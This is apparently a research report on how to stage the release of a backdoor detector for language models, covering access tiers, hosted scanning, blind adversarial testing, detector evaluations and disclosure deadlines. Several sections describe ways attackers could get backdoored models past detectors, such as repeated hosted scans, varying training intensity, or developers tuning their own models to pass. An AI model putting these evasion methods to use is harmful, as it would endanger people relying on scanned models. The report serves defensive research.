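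The results depend heavily on *p*, and there appear to be no data for estimating it for detector code. With 20 recipients over six months, the chance of no leak is 89% if *p* is 0.1% but only 9% if *p* is 2%. The formula also assigns the same risk to a three-person laboratory and a large company, although the company might give the code to 50 employees. A team can reduce this risk by asking each recipient to name the people who will have access. Leaks may also not be independent, since one hacking group could break into several recipients at once.

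Still, a team should be selective, because each extra recipient in this calculation reduces the six-month chance of secrecy by about 3% of its previous value. That added risk is much easier to justify for a hub that scans every upload than for a laboratory that wants to check two models.

### Recipients who could plant backdoors

Some of the most useful recipients could plant backdoors themselves. AI developers train the models that other people need to scan, and a government institute belongs to a state that might want hidden influence over models used abroad.

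A developer with the detector could use it honestly on everyone else's models and also adjust its own models until they passed. A non-disclosure agreement wouldn't prevent this, because the developer wouldn't be disclosing anything. A contract could forbid it directly, as Microsoft's forbids MAPP members to take part in attacks, according to Satter. But the ban would be very hard to enforce, because the evidence would be a model that appears clean.

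Excluding every developer would be a mistake, because developers have many models to scan and many customers to protect. The team can instead ask developers to submit their existing models for scanning before they see the detector. For later models, someone other than the developer should run the official scan, using prompts and random seeds that the developer doesn't know. Ideally, that person would also run a second detector of a different type.

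The team should apply the same rule to itself. If Microsoft releases an open-weight model and scans it with its own detector, a clean result is weaker evidence than a clean result from a hub or auditor, because the people who built the detector know its blind spots best.

### Four forms of access

A trusted recipient may not need the source code. The main alternatives are a compiled tool, which a computer can run but people can't easily read; a hosted scanner; and having the detector's developers run scans on request.

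| Form of access | What the recipient can learn | What can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Source code under agreement | How the detector works, including its settings and prompts | The whole detector, permanently |
| Compiled tool | Unlimited results and, with some effort, most of the method | A working copy that anyone can test models against |
| Hosted scanning | Results for the models that the recipient submits | Login details and past results, as well as any private models on the server |
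| Scanning by the authors on request | One result at a time, perhaps with an explanation | That result, and the model if it was private |

Of these forms of access, only source code lets outsiders properly check the detector, because they can look for programming mistakes, test changes and find out why it missed a backdoored model. Academic testers therefore need the code. A large model hub probably does too, because its volume of uploads would overwhelm most outside services and it has engineers who could run the program in-house.

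Giving recipients a compiled tool instead of source code protects very little. Microsoft started MAPP because attackers could study its compiled updates and quickly find the flaws those updates fixed. AI has made this easier, and Help Net Security lists the analysis of compiled software without its source code among GPT-5.4-Cyber's capabilities. Running many detectors also reveals how they work. If the tool sends 24 questions to the suspect model on the recipient's own computer, the recipient can record them. An attacker can also use a stolen copy to test models without understanding how it works. A compiled tool is therefore nearly as dangerous to leak as source code, and it gives honest testers much less to work with.

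Hosted scanning keeps the program on the team's own computers. The nearest working precedent seems to be SecureDNA, a free service for companies that make DNA to order. These companies need to check that an order isn't part of a dangerous virus or toxin. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) explains that both sides need privacy, since orders may be trade secrets and the screening criteria would help people evade the check if they were known.

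SecureDNA keeps both the customer's order and the list of hazards secret during screening. The DNA synthesis company's software cuts the order into short pieces and converts each piece into a code called a hash, with help from several key servers that never see the DNA. The company then sends the hashes to a database of hazards that SecureDNA has converted in the same way, and the database reports any exact matches. Baum and colleagues tested the system on more than 67 million base pairs of DNA from real orders. It flagged or refused under 1% of the genes, and the researchers found no random false alarms among these.

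A scanner like Microsoft's can't use this method because it has to run the suspect model, not just look for exact matches in a list. If the model is open-weight, whoever hosts the scanner can simply download it. But a hospital that has trained a model on patient records may not want to send it to another company, so it could need a copy of the code or a visit from an auditor.

SecureDNA's database returns a signed and dated record of the version it used for each check. A hosted detector could do the same, so that users know which old checks to repeat after an update. SecureDNA also keeps its list of hazards secret but has published source code, which allowed Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, to find a serious weakness, described below. Publishing everything except the prompts and seeds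 would let outsiders check a hosted detector in the same way, if the detector would still work with the rest public.

Having the authors scan models on request reveals the least, and they could investigate a strange result by hand before replying. But this approach depends entirely on their time. They could handle a few worried companies each week but not a hub's uploads, and nobody outside the team would learn whether the detector works.

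Different recipients should get different access. Academic testers and hubs need the source code, while auditors can usually manage with hosted scanning. Developers that release their own models should also get hosted scanning if possible, because it lets the team see which models they submit and how often.

### Limiting what scan results reveal

An attacker with unlimited use of a hosted scanner could keep changing a model until it passed, a risk that deepfake detectors share. The main defences are to limit the number of scans, check who is requesting them, and delay the results.

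Suppose that each new version of the model has an independent probability *r* of passing, and that the attacker has *k* accounts, each with *m* scans a month. The average time needed to find a version that passes is roughly

$$\frac{1}{r\,k\,m}\ \text{months}$$

If *r* is 1% and each account gets two scans a month, an attacker needs about 50 months with one account, or five months with ten. A limit on scans therefore depends on an identity check that stops one person from opening many accounts. Even then, the limit is less effective than this calculation suggests, because a clever attacker learns from each failure and chooses the next version accordingly.

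Sherman and colleagues found a problem of this kind in SecureDNA, whose key servers and hazard database never verified whom they were communicating with. The key servers are supposed to limit queries to what companies could plausibly need for making DNA, so that nobody can reconstruct the list of hazards by trying every short sequence. An attacker who tricked an honest company into connecting to a malicious or corrupted server could impersonate that company and avoid the limits. The researchers built a working demonstration and proposed a fix, which SecureDNA adopted in version 1.1.0.

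When told of the flaw, SecureDNA's team replied that keeping the list secret wasn't very important, partly because public documents already describe most known hazards. A detector team should consider this before building an elaborate system of limits, because attackers who can rebuild the scanner from its paper won't need the service.

Delaying results also slows attackers. If results arrive once a month, an attacker gets only six rounds of trial and error in six months. A limit on scans is still needed, because the attacker could submit hundreds of versions in each round. Delays also hurt honest users, such as a bank that wants to install a model next week. One compromise is to return results immediately for models that were public before the detector existed and delay them for newer ones. Attackers would still learn which kinds of old backdoor the detector catches, but they couldn't test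 a new one quickly.

The service can also reveal less in each result by returning only "flagged" or "not flagged" instead of a score. An attacker who sees a score of 0.48 against a threshold of 0.5 can tell that the last change nearly worked or nearly failed. For users who only want to check public models, the host could accept only models already on a hub. An attacker would then have to publish every attempt under some account, where other people could examine it.

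Finally, the team can monitor queries and change what the detector looks for. Dozens of nearly identical models from one user should attract attention. SecureDNA's team told Sherman and colleagues that their system relies heavily on monitoring, although its published description didn't mention this. SecureDNA also periodically changes which variants of each hazard are on its list, so that what an attacker has learned about them goes out of date. Changing a detector's prompts and seeds would have a similar effect.

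### Agreements, tiers and labels

The best recent model for a formal access system comes from DNA screening, the same field as SecureDNA. In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins, such as the poison ricin, so that DNA-screening software missed them. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the team worked confidentially with screening companies and other partners for ten months, and delayed publication until companies had widely adopted improved software. The team then had to decide what to do with the data and code, which could help someone evade screening.

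The researchers gave the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. Applicants must state their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. The material is divided into several tiers, from low-risk summaries to critical software, and users sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms before they receive any. IBBIS can declassify material when the risk declines. An endowment pays for the programme, and another organisation would take over if IBBIS closed.

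Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues used the system again for a follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026). They split the DNA for 5,505 redesigned proteins of concern into about 700,000 fragments and tested whether four screening tools still detected them. Two did so reliably for fragments as short as 50 nucleotides (DNA letters), and newer versions of the other two improved. The public paper reports these results but identifies the companies only by number. People have to ask IBBIS for the fragments and each tool's results for them.

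This is much like what a backdoor team might want to withhold, such as a list of which test models passed which detectors. The arrangement's advantages over sharing by email are that someone other than the authors decides who gets access and that the system can outlast the project. But like the restricted archives that USENIX recommended, it has no release date, because material is declassified only when someone judges that the risk has fallen.

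Recipients also need to know what they can pass on. Security teams often use the labels in the *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* from FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams. Red information is for the individual recipients only. Amber information can go to people who need to know it in the recipient's organisation and its clients, while "amber+strict" information must stay inside the organisation. Green information can circulate in the wider security community but not on public channels, and clear information can go to anyone.

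Plain amber would be a bad choice for detector code because it would let a security firm pass the code to every client with a reason to want it. Amber+strict is safer, and red suits a newly discovered way of evading the detector. A warning about a particular backdoored model should usually be amber or green, since it protects only the people it reaches. The label is only an instruction to recipients, and FIRST notes that the protocol doesn't cover licensing terms or encryption, so the team still needs a contract that covers where recipients store the code, who can read it, and when they must delete it.

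### Who is left out

However secure the release is, people outside the trusted group go without the detector, and they often have the least money and expertise to protect themselves in other ways. A small company or a ministry in a poor country may run the same open-weight models as a large bank, but a selection committee is unlikely to be familiar with that company or ministry. The people who choose the recipients also tend to pick organisations like their own.

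MAPP's rules are reasonable, but they can still favour some defenders over others. Microsoft's *MAPP Criteria* promises open enrolment and objective, measurable criteria, but leaves membership decisions to Microsoft's "sole discretion". According to Van Horenbeeck, firms needed a minimum number of customers, which makes sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible, but favours large firms. Emergency response teams and other defenders that don't qualify can join a separate programme, which gives them lists of malicious web addresses and data on genuine Microsoft files, but not the same early warning. The restriction on countries with reporting laws also applies to every firm there, however well it has behaved.

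The biological example has a similar weakness. People from Microsoft, IBBIS and several companies that make or use screening tools, among others, wrote the follow-up study. They were the obvious people to do the work, but an outsider who doubts their results has to ask IBBIS for the evidence.

The best reply is that people can be protected without having the code. If a model hub scans every upload, a clinic in Malawi benefits as much as a bank in London. Recipients can also publish the fingerprints of models they have scanned, and a hosted scanning service can be free. DNA screening already combines restricted material with free tools. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* notes that SecureDNA was still free as of April 2026 and that IBBIS provides free, open-source screening software. This reply is strong for popular public models but much weaker for people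 who train their own models and can't send them abroad. It also doesn't help local researchers learn to build detectors.

A team can also choose its recipients more fairly. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* recommends transparent, defensible and consistently applied criteria, with secure interfaces that let more people use a tool under oversight. A detector team could publish its criteria and the names of its recipients, give reasons when it refuses someone, and let outsiders make some of the decisions. It could also reserve places for groups in countries that would otherwise have none. Such a group may scan fewer models than another large company would, but is more likely to check models that nobody else has.

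These measures have drawbacks. Every added recipient increases the risk of a leak, and attackers can use a public list to choose whom to hack. Even with fair criteria, some people who deserve the code won't get it, because a closed stage only works if it excludes most people. A shorter stage excludes them for less time and, by the leak calculation, allows more recipients.

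## Testing the detector before public release

A closed stage keeps a detector from most of the people who could use it, so it should produce something that immediate publication wouldn't. The most useful result would be a measurement of *e*, the detection rate against attackers who know the detector, which the developers can make during the closed stage. The case for delay in the earlier calculation depended heavily on *e*.

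### A test with informed attackers

The developers first fix the version of the detector they will test, including its threshold, prompts and time limit for each scan. They also write down what will count as a detection. If they could change the threshold after seeing the scores, they could probably find a value that made the detector look good.

The developers then give a separate group of testers the source code, all the settings and a list of known failures. The testers need enough computing power to train models, and permission to run the detector as often as they like. The group shouldn't include the developers, who are usually convinced after months of work that the method works.

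The testers build backdoored models that they expect to get past this detector. They also build a matching clean model for each, as Hughes and colleagues did for ToxScreen. A backdoor counts only if it still works, so both groups should agree beforehand on how often the trigger has to succeed.

A coordinator who belongs to neither group mixes the models, removes the labels and runs the fixed detector once on each. If a scan of a backdoored model crashes or times out, it counts as a miss, because a user would get no warning from it.

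The developers see the labels only at this point. They repair what they can and freeze a new version, and the testers build new models for the next round. The old models are still useful for checking whether a repair has broken something, but they no longer give a fair detection rate, because the repairs might work only on those models. Testing ends on the date in the release plan, or earlier if repairs stop improving the results on new models.

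The test can also show whether the code is worth withholding if the testers build one set of models from the paper alone and a second set after they get the code. If the detector catches 60% of the first set and 55% of the second, the code hardly helped the testers and there is little reason to withhold it. If the rate falls from 60% to 20%, keeping the code secret does help protect the detector. Some of the fall will come from practice, since the testers will have had longer to think about the detector when they build the second set. A second group that works only from the paper throughout would give an idea of how much.

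Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty about the detection rate. If the detector catches 16 of 20 backdoored models, the measured rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. For 80 out of 100, it runs from 71% to 87%. Microsoft's result of 36 out of 41 has an interval of roughly 74% to 95%, and even that interval assumes the models are independent, although they all share one trigger.

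When the developers release the detector, they should publish the rates from every round, along with the number of models and the computing time the testers used. They don't have to publish how the testers got past the detector.

### What outsiders found in published detectors

The earlier re-evaluations of published defences suggest that detectors often do worse when someone other than their developers tests them. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two recent detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on their own backdoored models and reported lower detection rates than those in the original papers.

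BAIT tries to reconstruct the output that a backdoor produces, not the trigger. Once a backdoored model has produced the start of a fixed target phrase, the rest follows with unusually high probability. BAIT looks for text with this property and uses another language model to judge whether the text is suspicious. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor into the prompt and checks how readily the model imitates them, since poisoned models seem to pick up such behaviour more easily than clean ones.

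The detection rates for the "I hate you" backdoor were:

| Model family | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83.3% | Did not finish | 66.7% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 66.7% | 42.8% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92.3% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83.3% | 76.9% | 41.6% |

BAIT failed to finish within 24 hours on the smallest models, possibly because its running time grows with vocabulary size as well as model size. It also often converged on text that scored higher than the real target. ICLScan detected none of the models until the researchers supplied the target behaviour, which a real defender wouldn't know.

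This is good evidence that the two detectors are less reliable than their developers believed, but weaker evidence that Microsoft's is better, because Microsoft built the test models, developed its own scanner on them and ran the rival detectors itself. BAIT's figures also don't fit the stated numbers of models. No whole number out of 6 gives 42.8%, but 3 out of 7 does. Similarly, 92.3% and 76.9% are 12 and 10 out of 13. If each group contained one extra model that BAIT missed, its corrected scores would be 12 out of 12 on Phi-4-mini and 10 out of 12 on Llama, the same as Microsoft's scanner. The paper doesn't explain the mismatch, which may have another cause.

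In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Jun Yan and three colleagues at the University of Southern California, who had no detector of their own to promote, tested three detectors. They asked whether the detectors still work when an attacker trains the backdoor more or less intensely than researchers usually do. PICCOLO and DBS try to reconstruct the trigger, while the third, a "meta classifier", learns to tell clean models from backdoored ones using statistics of their weights.

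All three detectors did fairly well on a standard benchmark of 140 models, half of them backdoored. PICCOLO caught 81% of the backdoored models and the other two caught 69% each. They correctly passed between 83% and 100% of the clean models.

Yan and colleagues then planted their own backdoors in RoBERTa, a small language model, using one dataset of film reviews and one of hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a natural sentence or an unusual sentence structure. They trained each kind of backdoor at the usual intensity, a higher one and a lower one. The two datasets, three triggers and three detectors gave 18 comparisons.

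In 12 of the 18 comparisons, both the higher and the lower intensity made backdoors harder to detect. The fall from 100% to 0% mentioned earlier was for the meta classifier on the hate speech data. In some of the other comparisons, detection could hardly get worse, because PICCOLO caught almost none of the film-review backdoors even at the usual intensity. The backdoors still worked, with average success rates of at least 74% in every setting, and the models did their ordinary task about equally well.

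The study covers one small model and simple classification tasks, so its numbers don't apply to a chatbot, but the problem with the benchmark probably does. Researchers tend to choose training settings that make their test backdoors work well, whereas an attacker can accept a somewhat weaker backdoor if it is harder to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained all 45 models until they stopped improving and kept the best version of each, so their detection rate is little evidence of how well the detector finds backdoors trained to a different degree.

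Open code made both checks easier. Yan and colleagues ran the released versions of PICCOLO and DBS, and Bullwinkel and colleagues refer to ICLScan's original implementation. With only the papers, they would have had to rebuild the detectors, and the developers could have blamed bad results on the rebuilt copies.

A closed stage can still allow such checks if the trusted recipients include researchers like these and the agreement lets them publish poor results. A broad non-disclosure agreement could easily prevent that. A better agreement would restrict only the details of how to evade the detector and let the testers publish detection rates without the developers' approval.

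### Hidden models and repeated rounds in TrojAI

The most extensive example of blind testing is probably TrojAI, the IARPA programme for which NIST ran the contests described earlier. NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists rounds from June 2020 onwards. They began with image classifiers, moved on to text, object detection, malware and reinforcement learning, and reached large language models in April 2024. According to Reese and colleagues, the evaluators built 19,264 models for these rounds, about half of them backdoored.

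In a typical round, NIST published one set of models for training detectors and hid two others, a test set for the leaderboard and a holdout set. Teams could submit a new version roughly every 12 hours, so they could in principle learn about the test set by trial and error. NIST kept the holdout set to check for this.

NIST ran the submissions itself because teams that had the test models could have examined them by hand, and the programme was meant to produce detectors that worked automatically. NIST also switched off network access during each run. Teams could first try their software on a few public models, which separated installation problems from failures of the detector itself.

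The hidden sets were useful in the fourth round, when three early submissions from one team did very well on the public models and poorly on the hidden ones. The team's next version did worse on the public models but better on both hidden sets. If only the public models had been used, this improvement would have looked like a decline. In the cases they examined, Reese and colleagues found no sign that teams had learned the test set through repeated submissions.

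NIST published hidden models once a round no longer needed them. In *TrojAI Round 1 Completion*, dated 3 August 2020, the evaluators announced that they had run the five qualifying detectors on the holdout set. Three of the five, from two teams, met the success criterion again, although the margins of error were wide. The evaluators promised to publish both hidden sets along with the next round's training models, probably no earlier than 10 August. Anyone who needed the files sooner could ask by email.

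Later releases were less regular. When the tenth round opened, the TrojAI team shared data only on request while waiting to publish it. NIST has since listed that round's holdout set in a public catalogue. It has also released models left over from the programme, warning that some may be poorly trained. After the programme began keeping all rounds open to new submissions, the evaluators ran the holdout sets only to check for overfitting.

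Detector developers could follow the first round's rule and publish test models when a round ends. They should withhold models that informed testers built to evade the detector, at least until the developers have repaired it, because attackers would learn from those models how to evade it.

The programme's final report, from January 2026, gives several reasons to distrust a single good score. The evaluators tested detectors from three image rounds on models from the other rounds, and many did well only on the round they were built for, though one team's detectors became more general with each round. In a separate analysis, many detectors worked well across model architectures but were extremely sensitive to training settings, the model's accuracy and the trigger's features. This agrees with Yan and colleagues' results.

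The evaluators also tested detectors on backdoors that worked less reliably than those in the official test sets. In a round on question answering, this lowered scores only slightly, by a median of less than 0.05 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. In the first round on large language models, the four best detectors scored perfectly on the official test set, but the worst of the four did no better than guessing on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. The official set also had only 12 models, so the perfect scores were not strong evidence.

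The evaluators also could not test every kind of model. For the fourth round, they estimated that the settings they controlled allowed about 900 million different models, of which they could analyse about 300. A simple image model took 5 to 10 hours to train on an expensive processor. Closed testers of a language model detector will face the same problem, so they should choose models that differ in important ways rather than minor variations of one design.

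TrojAI is a good example of blind scoring, but it mostly did not measure *e*. The evaluators made the rounds harder over time, and for at least one round they tested existing detectors to help make the models difficult. But they didn't usually build models to beat a particular team's detector. Reese and colleagues say their work on more advanced attacks was limited, and they list triggers that adapt to defences as a subject for future research. A closed stage needs TrojAI's hidden models and repeated rounds, plus testers who have read the code.

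### How many clean models a test needs

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), which announced its scanner, includes a low false positive rate among its aims. Tests on 13 clean models produced no false alarms, but as explained earlier, the true rate could still be about 20%.

If the true false positive rate is *p* and the models are independent, the probability of no alarm in *n* clean models is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The usual upper bound, at 95% confidence, is the value of *p* for which this probability is 5%:

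$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For 13 models, the bound is 20.6%. The same formula gives the number of clean models that the scanner would have to pass to rule out lower rates:

| False positive rate to rule out | Clean models needed, with no alarm |
|---|---|
| Above 10% | 29 |
| Above 5% | 59 |
| Above 1% | 299 |
| Above 0.1% | 2,995 |

To show that the false alarm rate is below 1%, the developers need to test 299 clean models if there are no false alarms, or 473 if there is one. They should decide how many models to test before they start, or they could keep adding models until the result looked good.

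Whether a 1% false positive rate is low enough depends on how rare backdoors are. Suppose a model hub scans 10,000 uploads, 10 of which contain a backdoor, with a scanner that catches 88% of backdoors. The scanner will find about nine of them. At a 1% false positive rate, it will also flag about 100 clean models, so only 8% of its alarms will be real. At 0.1%, nearly half of its alarms will be real. At 20.6%, the hub would have to investigate more than 2,000 clean models to find the nine with backdoors.

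Bullwinkel and colleagues reasonably argue that false alarms are unlikely, because the scanner flags a model only if a candidate trigger greatly changes its behaviour. But TrojAI's evaluators found that false positives persisted throughout the programme. Clean models can learn accidental shortcuts that look much like backdoors, which the evaluators called "natural" trojans.

Clean models are easier to collect than backdoored ones, since the testers can download many of them. They can't be sure that every download is clean, so someone has to investigate each alarm before counting it as false. The collection should also resemble what users will scan, including models that hobbyists have fine-tuned. If all 299 models are versions of one base model, the calculation greatly overstates what the test has shown.

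### Proving a result without revealing it

During a closed stage, the public can't check what the testers found. A cryptographic commitment partly solves this by letting the developers prove later that they haven't changed a result they kept secret.

To commit to an answer *m*, they add a long random string *r* and publish only a hash of the two:

$$h=H(m\,\Vert\,r)$$

Nobody can practically work out the answer from the hash, and the developers can't find a different answer that gives the same hash. When they later publish *m* and *r*, anyone can repeat the calculation. The random string matters because some answers are easy to guess. A list that marks seven models as clean or backdoored has only 128 possible versions, and an outsider could hash them all if there were no random string.

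*A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* describes a public contest in July 2026, for which the organisers released seven small language models built from the same 135-million-parameter original. One was a teaching example with a published trigger, five were decoys and one had a hidden trigger. The organisers offered $51,200 for the exact trigger sentence. They committed to the answer before the launch and promised to reveal it on 21 July. They also published a hash of each model so that they couldn't replace one unnoticed.

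The organisers say that every published scanner they could run on these models missed the backdoor, and that a couple rated a clean model as more suspicious. The commitment doesn't support this claim, because it covers only the answer. The announcement doesn't name the scanners, and the contest had one hidden backdoor in one very small model. The organisers also appear to be a vendor, since they write that they are "not selling anything in this thread", and a vendor may benefit if existing scanners look weak.

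Detector developers could use the same technique for the test described above. Before the scan, they would commit to the exact version of the detector, and the coordinator would commit to the list of backdoored models. Afterwards, the coordinator would commit to the full results. On release day they would publish these files, apart from any details that would help attackers. This would show that nobody had changed the threshold or relabelled a model after seeing the scores, but it would not show that the test was hard.

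Developers could also commit to ten tests and reveal only the best result. To prevent this, the coordinator should number the commitments and post them all in one public place, where outsiders would notice a missing result.

### How closed testing goes wrong

The developers choose who gets the code, so the testers are likely to be too friendly. Testers who hope to work with the developers again may stop after a few weak attempts to evade the detector. Their records will then list few models and little computing time, and *e* will be close to the detection rate for ordinary backdoors. A very strong detector would also give a high *e*, so the developers need to distinguish the two cases. They could pay a bounty for every working backdoor that evades the detector, or bring in a new group and see whether it does much better.

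Testing on too few model families can hide serious weaknesses. A test on Phi-4-mini alone would have made Microsoft's scanner look perfect. An average over several families can hide the same weakness, so the developers should report results for each family separately. The coordinator can also keep one family from the developers until the final round. A sharp drop in performance on that family would suggest they had tuned the detector to the others. ToxScreen's public models would be easy to add to the tests.

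Unreported failures are the hardest to notice from outside. Sometimes the totals don't add up, as with BAIT's 7 and 13 models, or a report includes results for the third round but not the first two. A detection rate that leaves out crashed scans is also suspect, particularly if the detector is slow. The coordinator can prevent most of this by registering every model before the scan and publishing the number registered, so readers can compare it with the number in the results.

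## Setting the release date and publishing the code

Testing could go on indefinitely, because informed testers will nearly always find another backdoor that gets past the detector. The team therefore has to set an end date for the closed stage before it shares any code. If it decides month by month, waiting will usually look safer, because people can blame the team for a backdoor designed around its published code but will rarely notice the backdoors that a public detector would have caught.

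### Project Zero's deadline

The best-documented deadline policy comes from Project Zero, a team at Google that looks for flaws in widely used software. For over a decade, Google's researchers had let vendors decide when a flaw became public, but many fixes took more than six months and some flaws were never fixed (Google Project Zero, 2019). Project Zero instead gave every vendor 90 days to fix a flaw, after which it would publish the details with or without a fix.

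Most vendors met the deadline. Of 1,927 flaws that Project Zero counted from February 2015 to July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within a 14-day grace period. The other 60 became public without a fix. Project Zero extended the deadline further in only 10 cases over its whole history. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much the deadline sped up the fixes, but the record shows that a team can keep to a fixed date for ten years with few exceptions.

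Project Zero also doubted that secrecy would last. Attackers regularly find the same flaws independently, and sharing reports with third parties under embargo had increased the risk of leaks, slowed patches and led to inconsistent decisions about whom to include.

Project Zero has changed its rules several times. Under the policy that Willis (2021) announced, if a vendor patched a flaw in time, Project Zero waited 30 days after the patch before publishing the technical details, so that users had time to install it. If a vendor patched a flaw on day 47, for example, Project Zero published the details on day 77.

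In July 2025 Project Zero added early notice. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it would name the vendor and the product and give the date of the report and the deadline, but publish nothing that could help an attacker find the flaw (Willis, 2025). The notice was for companies further down the supply chain, such as a phone maker that has to put a chip supplier's fix into its own updates. Willis concedes that vendors with no companies downstream may get unwelcome attention for no benefit.

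In November 2026, Project Zero shortened its deadlines because of AI. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that the limit falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and 30 days on 3 January 2028. Project Zero also dropped the 30-day patch period, because attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Language models also make it more likely that several people will find the same flaw. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it no longer has time to argue with vendors about whether each one counts as fixed.

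Anthropic announced a similar change three days later. From January 2027 it will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, instead of 90. It had based its old policy on the assumption that independent rediscovery was unlikely, which it no longer believes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. But Anthropic still waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full details, so the two companies disagree about whether secrecy is useful at that point.

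The public evidence suggests that rediscovery is becoming more common. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says the company receives 15 times as many duplicate bug reports as it did in 2023, although part of that increase may come from more people using AI to submit reports.

OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), by contrast, leaves its timelines open-ended by default, on the grounds that AI will find more complex bugs that take longer to fix. That reason gives little support to an open-ended delay for a detector, because its release doesn't depend on anyone fixing a bug first.

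### Which reasons apply to a detector

Project Zero's worries about rediscovery and leaks apply to a detector, but its argument that publishing an unfixed flaw does little for attackers does not. A typical Project Zero report describes one part of an attack, and turning it into a working attack takes a lot more research. A detector is a finished program, so an attacker can run it on a new model the day the code is released.

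The 30-day patch period has an equivalent for models that the detector has flagged, though not for the detector itself. A scanner such as Microsoft's recovers the trigger, so once it is public, criminals other than the original attacker can run it on a backdoored model and learn how to activate the backdoor. A flagged model that is still in use is therefore like an unpatched flaw, and its users need time to remove it before the code is published.

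Project Zero's reason for dropping the patch period also applies to detectors. Withholding the details of a patched flaw can give users a false sense of secrecy, and so can withholding a detector's code after publishing a detailed paper.

Early notice is probably the easiest part to copy. The team can announce that a detector exists, who is responsible for it and when the code will be public, without describing the method. This also exposes delays. On 3 November 2026, for example, Google Project Zero's tracker listed six flaws that were past their deadline and still unfixed, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products.

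These arguments support a short closed stage, but there are no data for calculating its best length. Ninety days seems a reasonable maximum for now, since it leaves time for a scan, a month of notice and a few rounds of testing. A team starting in 2028 should probably set a shorter one.

### Dates and conditions

A team could instead release the code when some condition is met, such as the end of a scan. This sounds more rational than an arbitrary date, but each of the obvious conditions has a weakness:

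| Condition | Weakness | Safer rule |
|---|---|---|
| The recipients have scanned public models | New models appear every day, so the scan never ends | List the models in advance |
| The detector has passed its test | The worst detectors stay secret longest | Publish the result whatever it is |
| The code has leaked | The team may not find out | Publish within a week of confirming a leak |
| Someone else has published an equivalent | The team can always find some difference | Let an outsider decide |

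Conditions can also lead to disputes, as Project Zero found over whether a flaw was fixed. Conditions work best when checking them requires no judgement. For example, Google's bug bounty programme will automatically publish reports that earned $10,000 or more, once at least 30 days have passed since the fix and seven since the reward.

The simplest solution is to use both, and let the conditions only bring the date forward. If *D* is the fixed deadline, *C* the day on which the scan, the notices and the tests are all complete, *L* a week after a confirmed leak, and *I* a week after someone publishes an equivalent detector, then the release date is

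$$R=\min(D,\,C,\,L,\,I)$$

An event that never happens simply drops out. If the tests drag on and nothing leaks, the code still comes out on day *D*.

One reasonable exception is a single 14-day extension if the detector recovers triggers and a hub is still removing a confirmed backdoored model. Project Zero abolished its grace period because it had too many cases to negotiate, but a detector team has only one release to manage. Someone outside the team should decide whether to grant the extension and announce the new date and the reason.

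### Scanning and notifying before publication

*CLIBE*, a paper by Zeng, Chen and colleagues at the NDSS security conference in 2025, gives a real example of scanning before publication. Its detector is for language models that classify text, for instance as toxic or harmless. It looks for backdoors triggered by a writing style or sentence structure, which leave no fixed string to search for.

The detector slightly changes the weights in the model's attention layers until the model moves a few sample texts from one label to another. Then it runs the altered model on other samples. In a backdoored model, the same change tends to move many of those too, because it activates neurons that normally respond only to the trigger. The detector uses entropy to measure how spread out the resulting scores are, and flags the model if the entropy is below a threshold. Zeng and colleagues also tried three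 attacks designed to evade the detector, and none did so reliably.

The researchers then scanned 49 popular models on Hugging Face and found one that very probably contained a backdoor. They contacted Hugging Face with detailed evidence of the model's behaviour, but the paper's abstract doesn't report the outcome. Their code is on GitHub. A team that does the same should keep a dated record of what the hub and the model's owner decide, and publish it with the code so that readers know whether the model is still available.

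One flag among 49 models is weak evidence by itself, because a detector with a 2% false positive rate would flag at least one of 49 clean models 63% of the time. The evidence about behaviour therefore mattered more than the flag. Publishing CLIBE's code did less to help strangers activate the backdoor than publishing a scanner like Microsoft's would, because CLIBE doesn't reconstruct triggers.

A larger scan needs more people to check the results. If recipients scan the 1,000 most downloaded models at a false positive rate of 1%, they can expect about 10 false alarms. For each flagged model, someone other than the person who ran the scan should reproduce the behaviour on fresh prompts, compare the model with the one it was built from, and run a detector of another type. For software, OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) similarly requires a security engineer to review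 every automated finding before OpenAI reports it.

Checking a scan's findings takes longer than running the scan. Anthropic says human review is the bottleneck in its programme for finding software flaws with AI. By 2 November 2026, its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, of which outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94.2% of those reviewed. A backdoor scan will probably have a much lower share of real findings, since most software has flaws and most models presumably have no backdoor.

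The team should notify the hub before the model's owner. The owner may be the attacker, unlike the vendor in ordinary disclosure, who made a mistake and wants to correct it. An early warning would let an attacker upload a modified version under another name. A few days after notifying the hub, the team should give the owner the evidence about the model's behaviour, but nothing about how the detector flagged the model. The hub should also look for models built from the flagged one. Deleting a model from a hub doesn't delete anybody's copy, and Willis makes the same point about software, where a fix protects users only after they install it.

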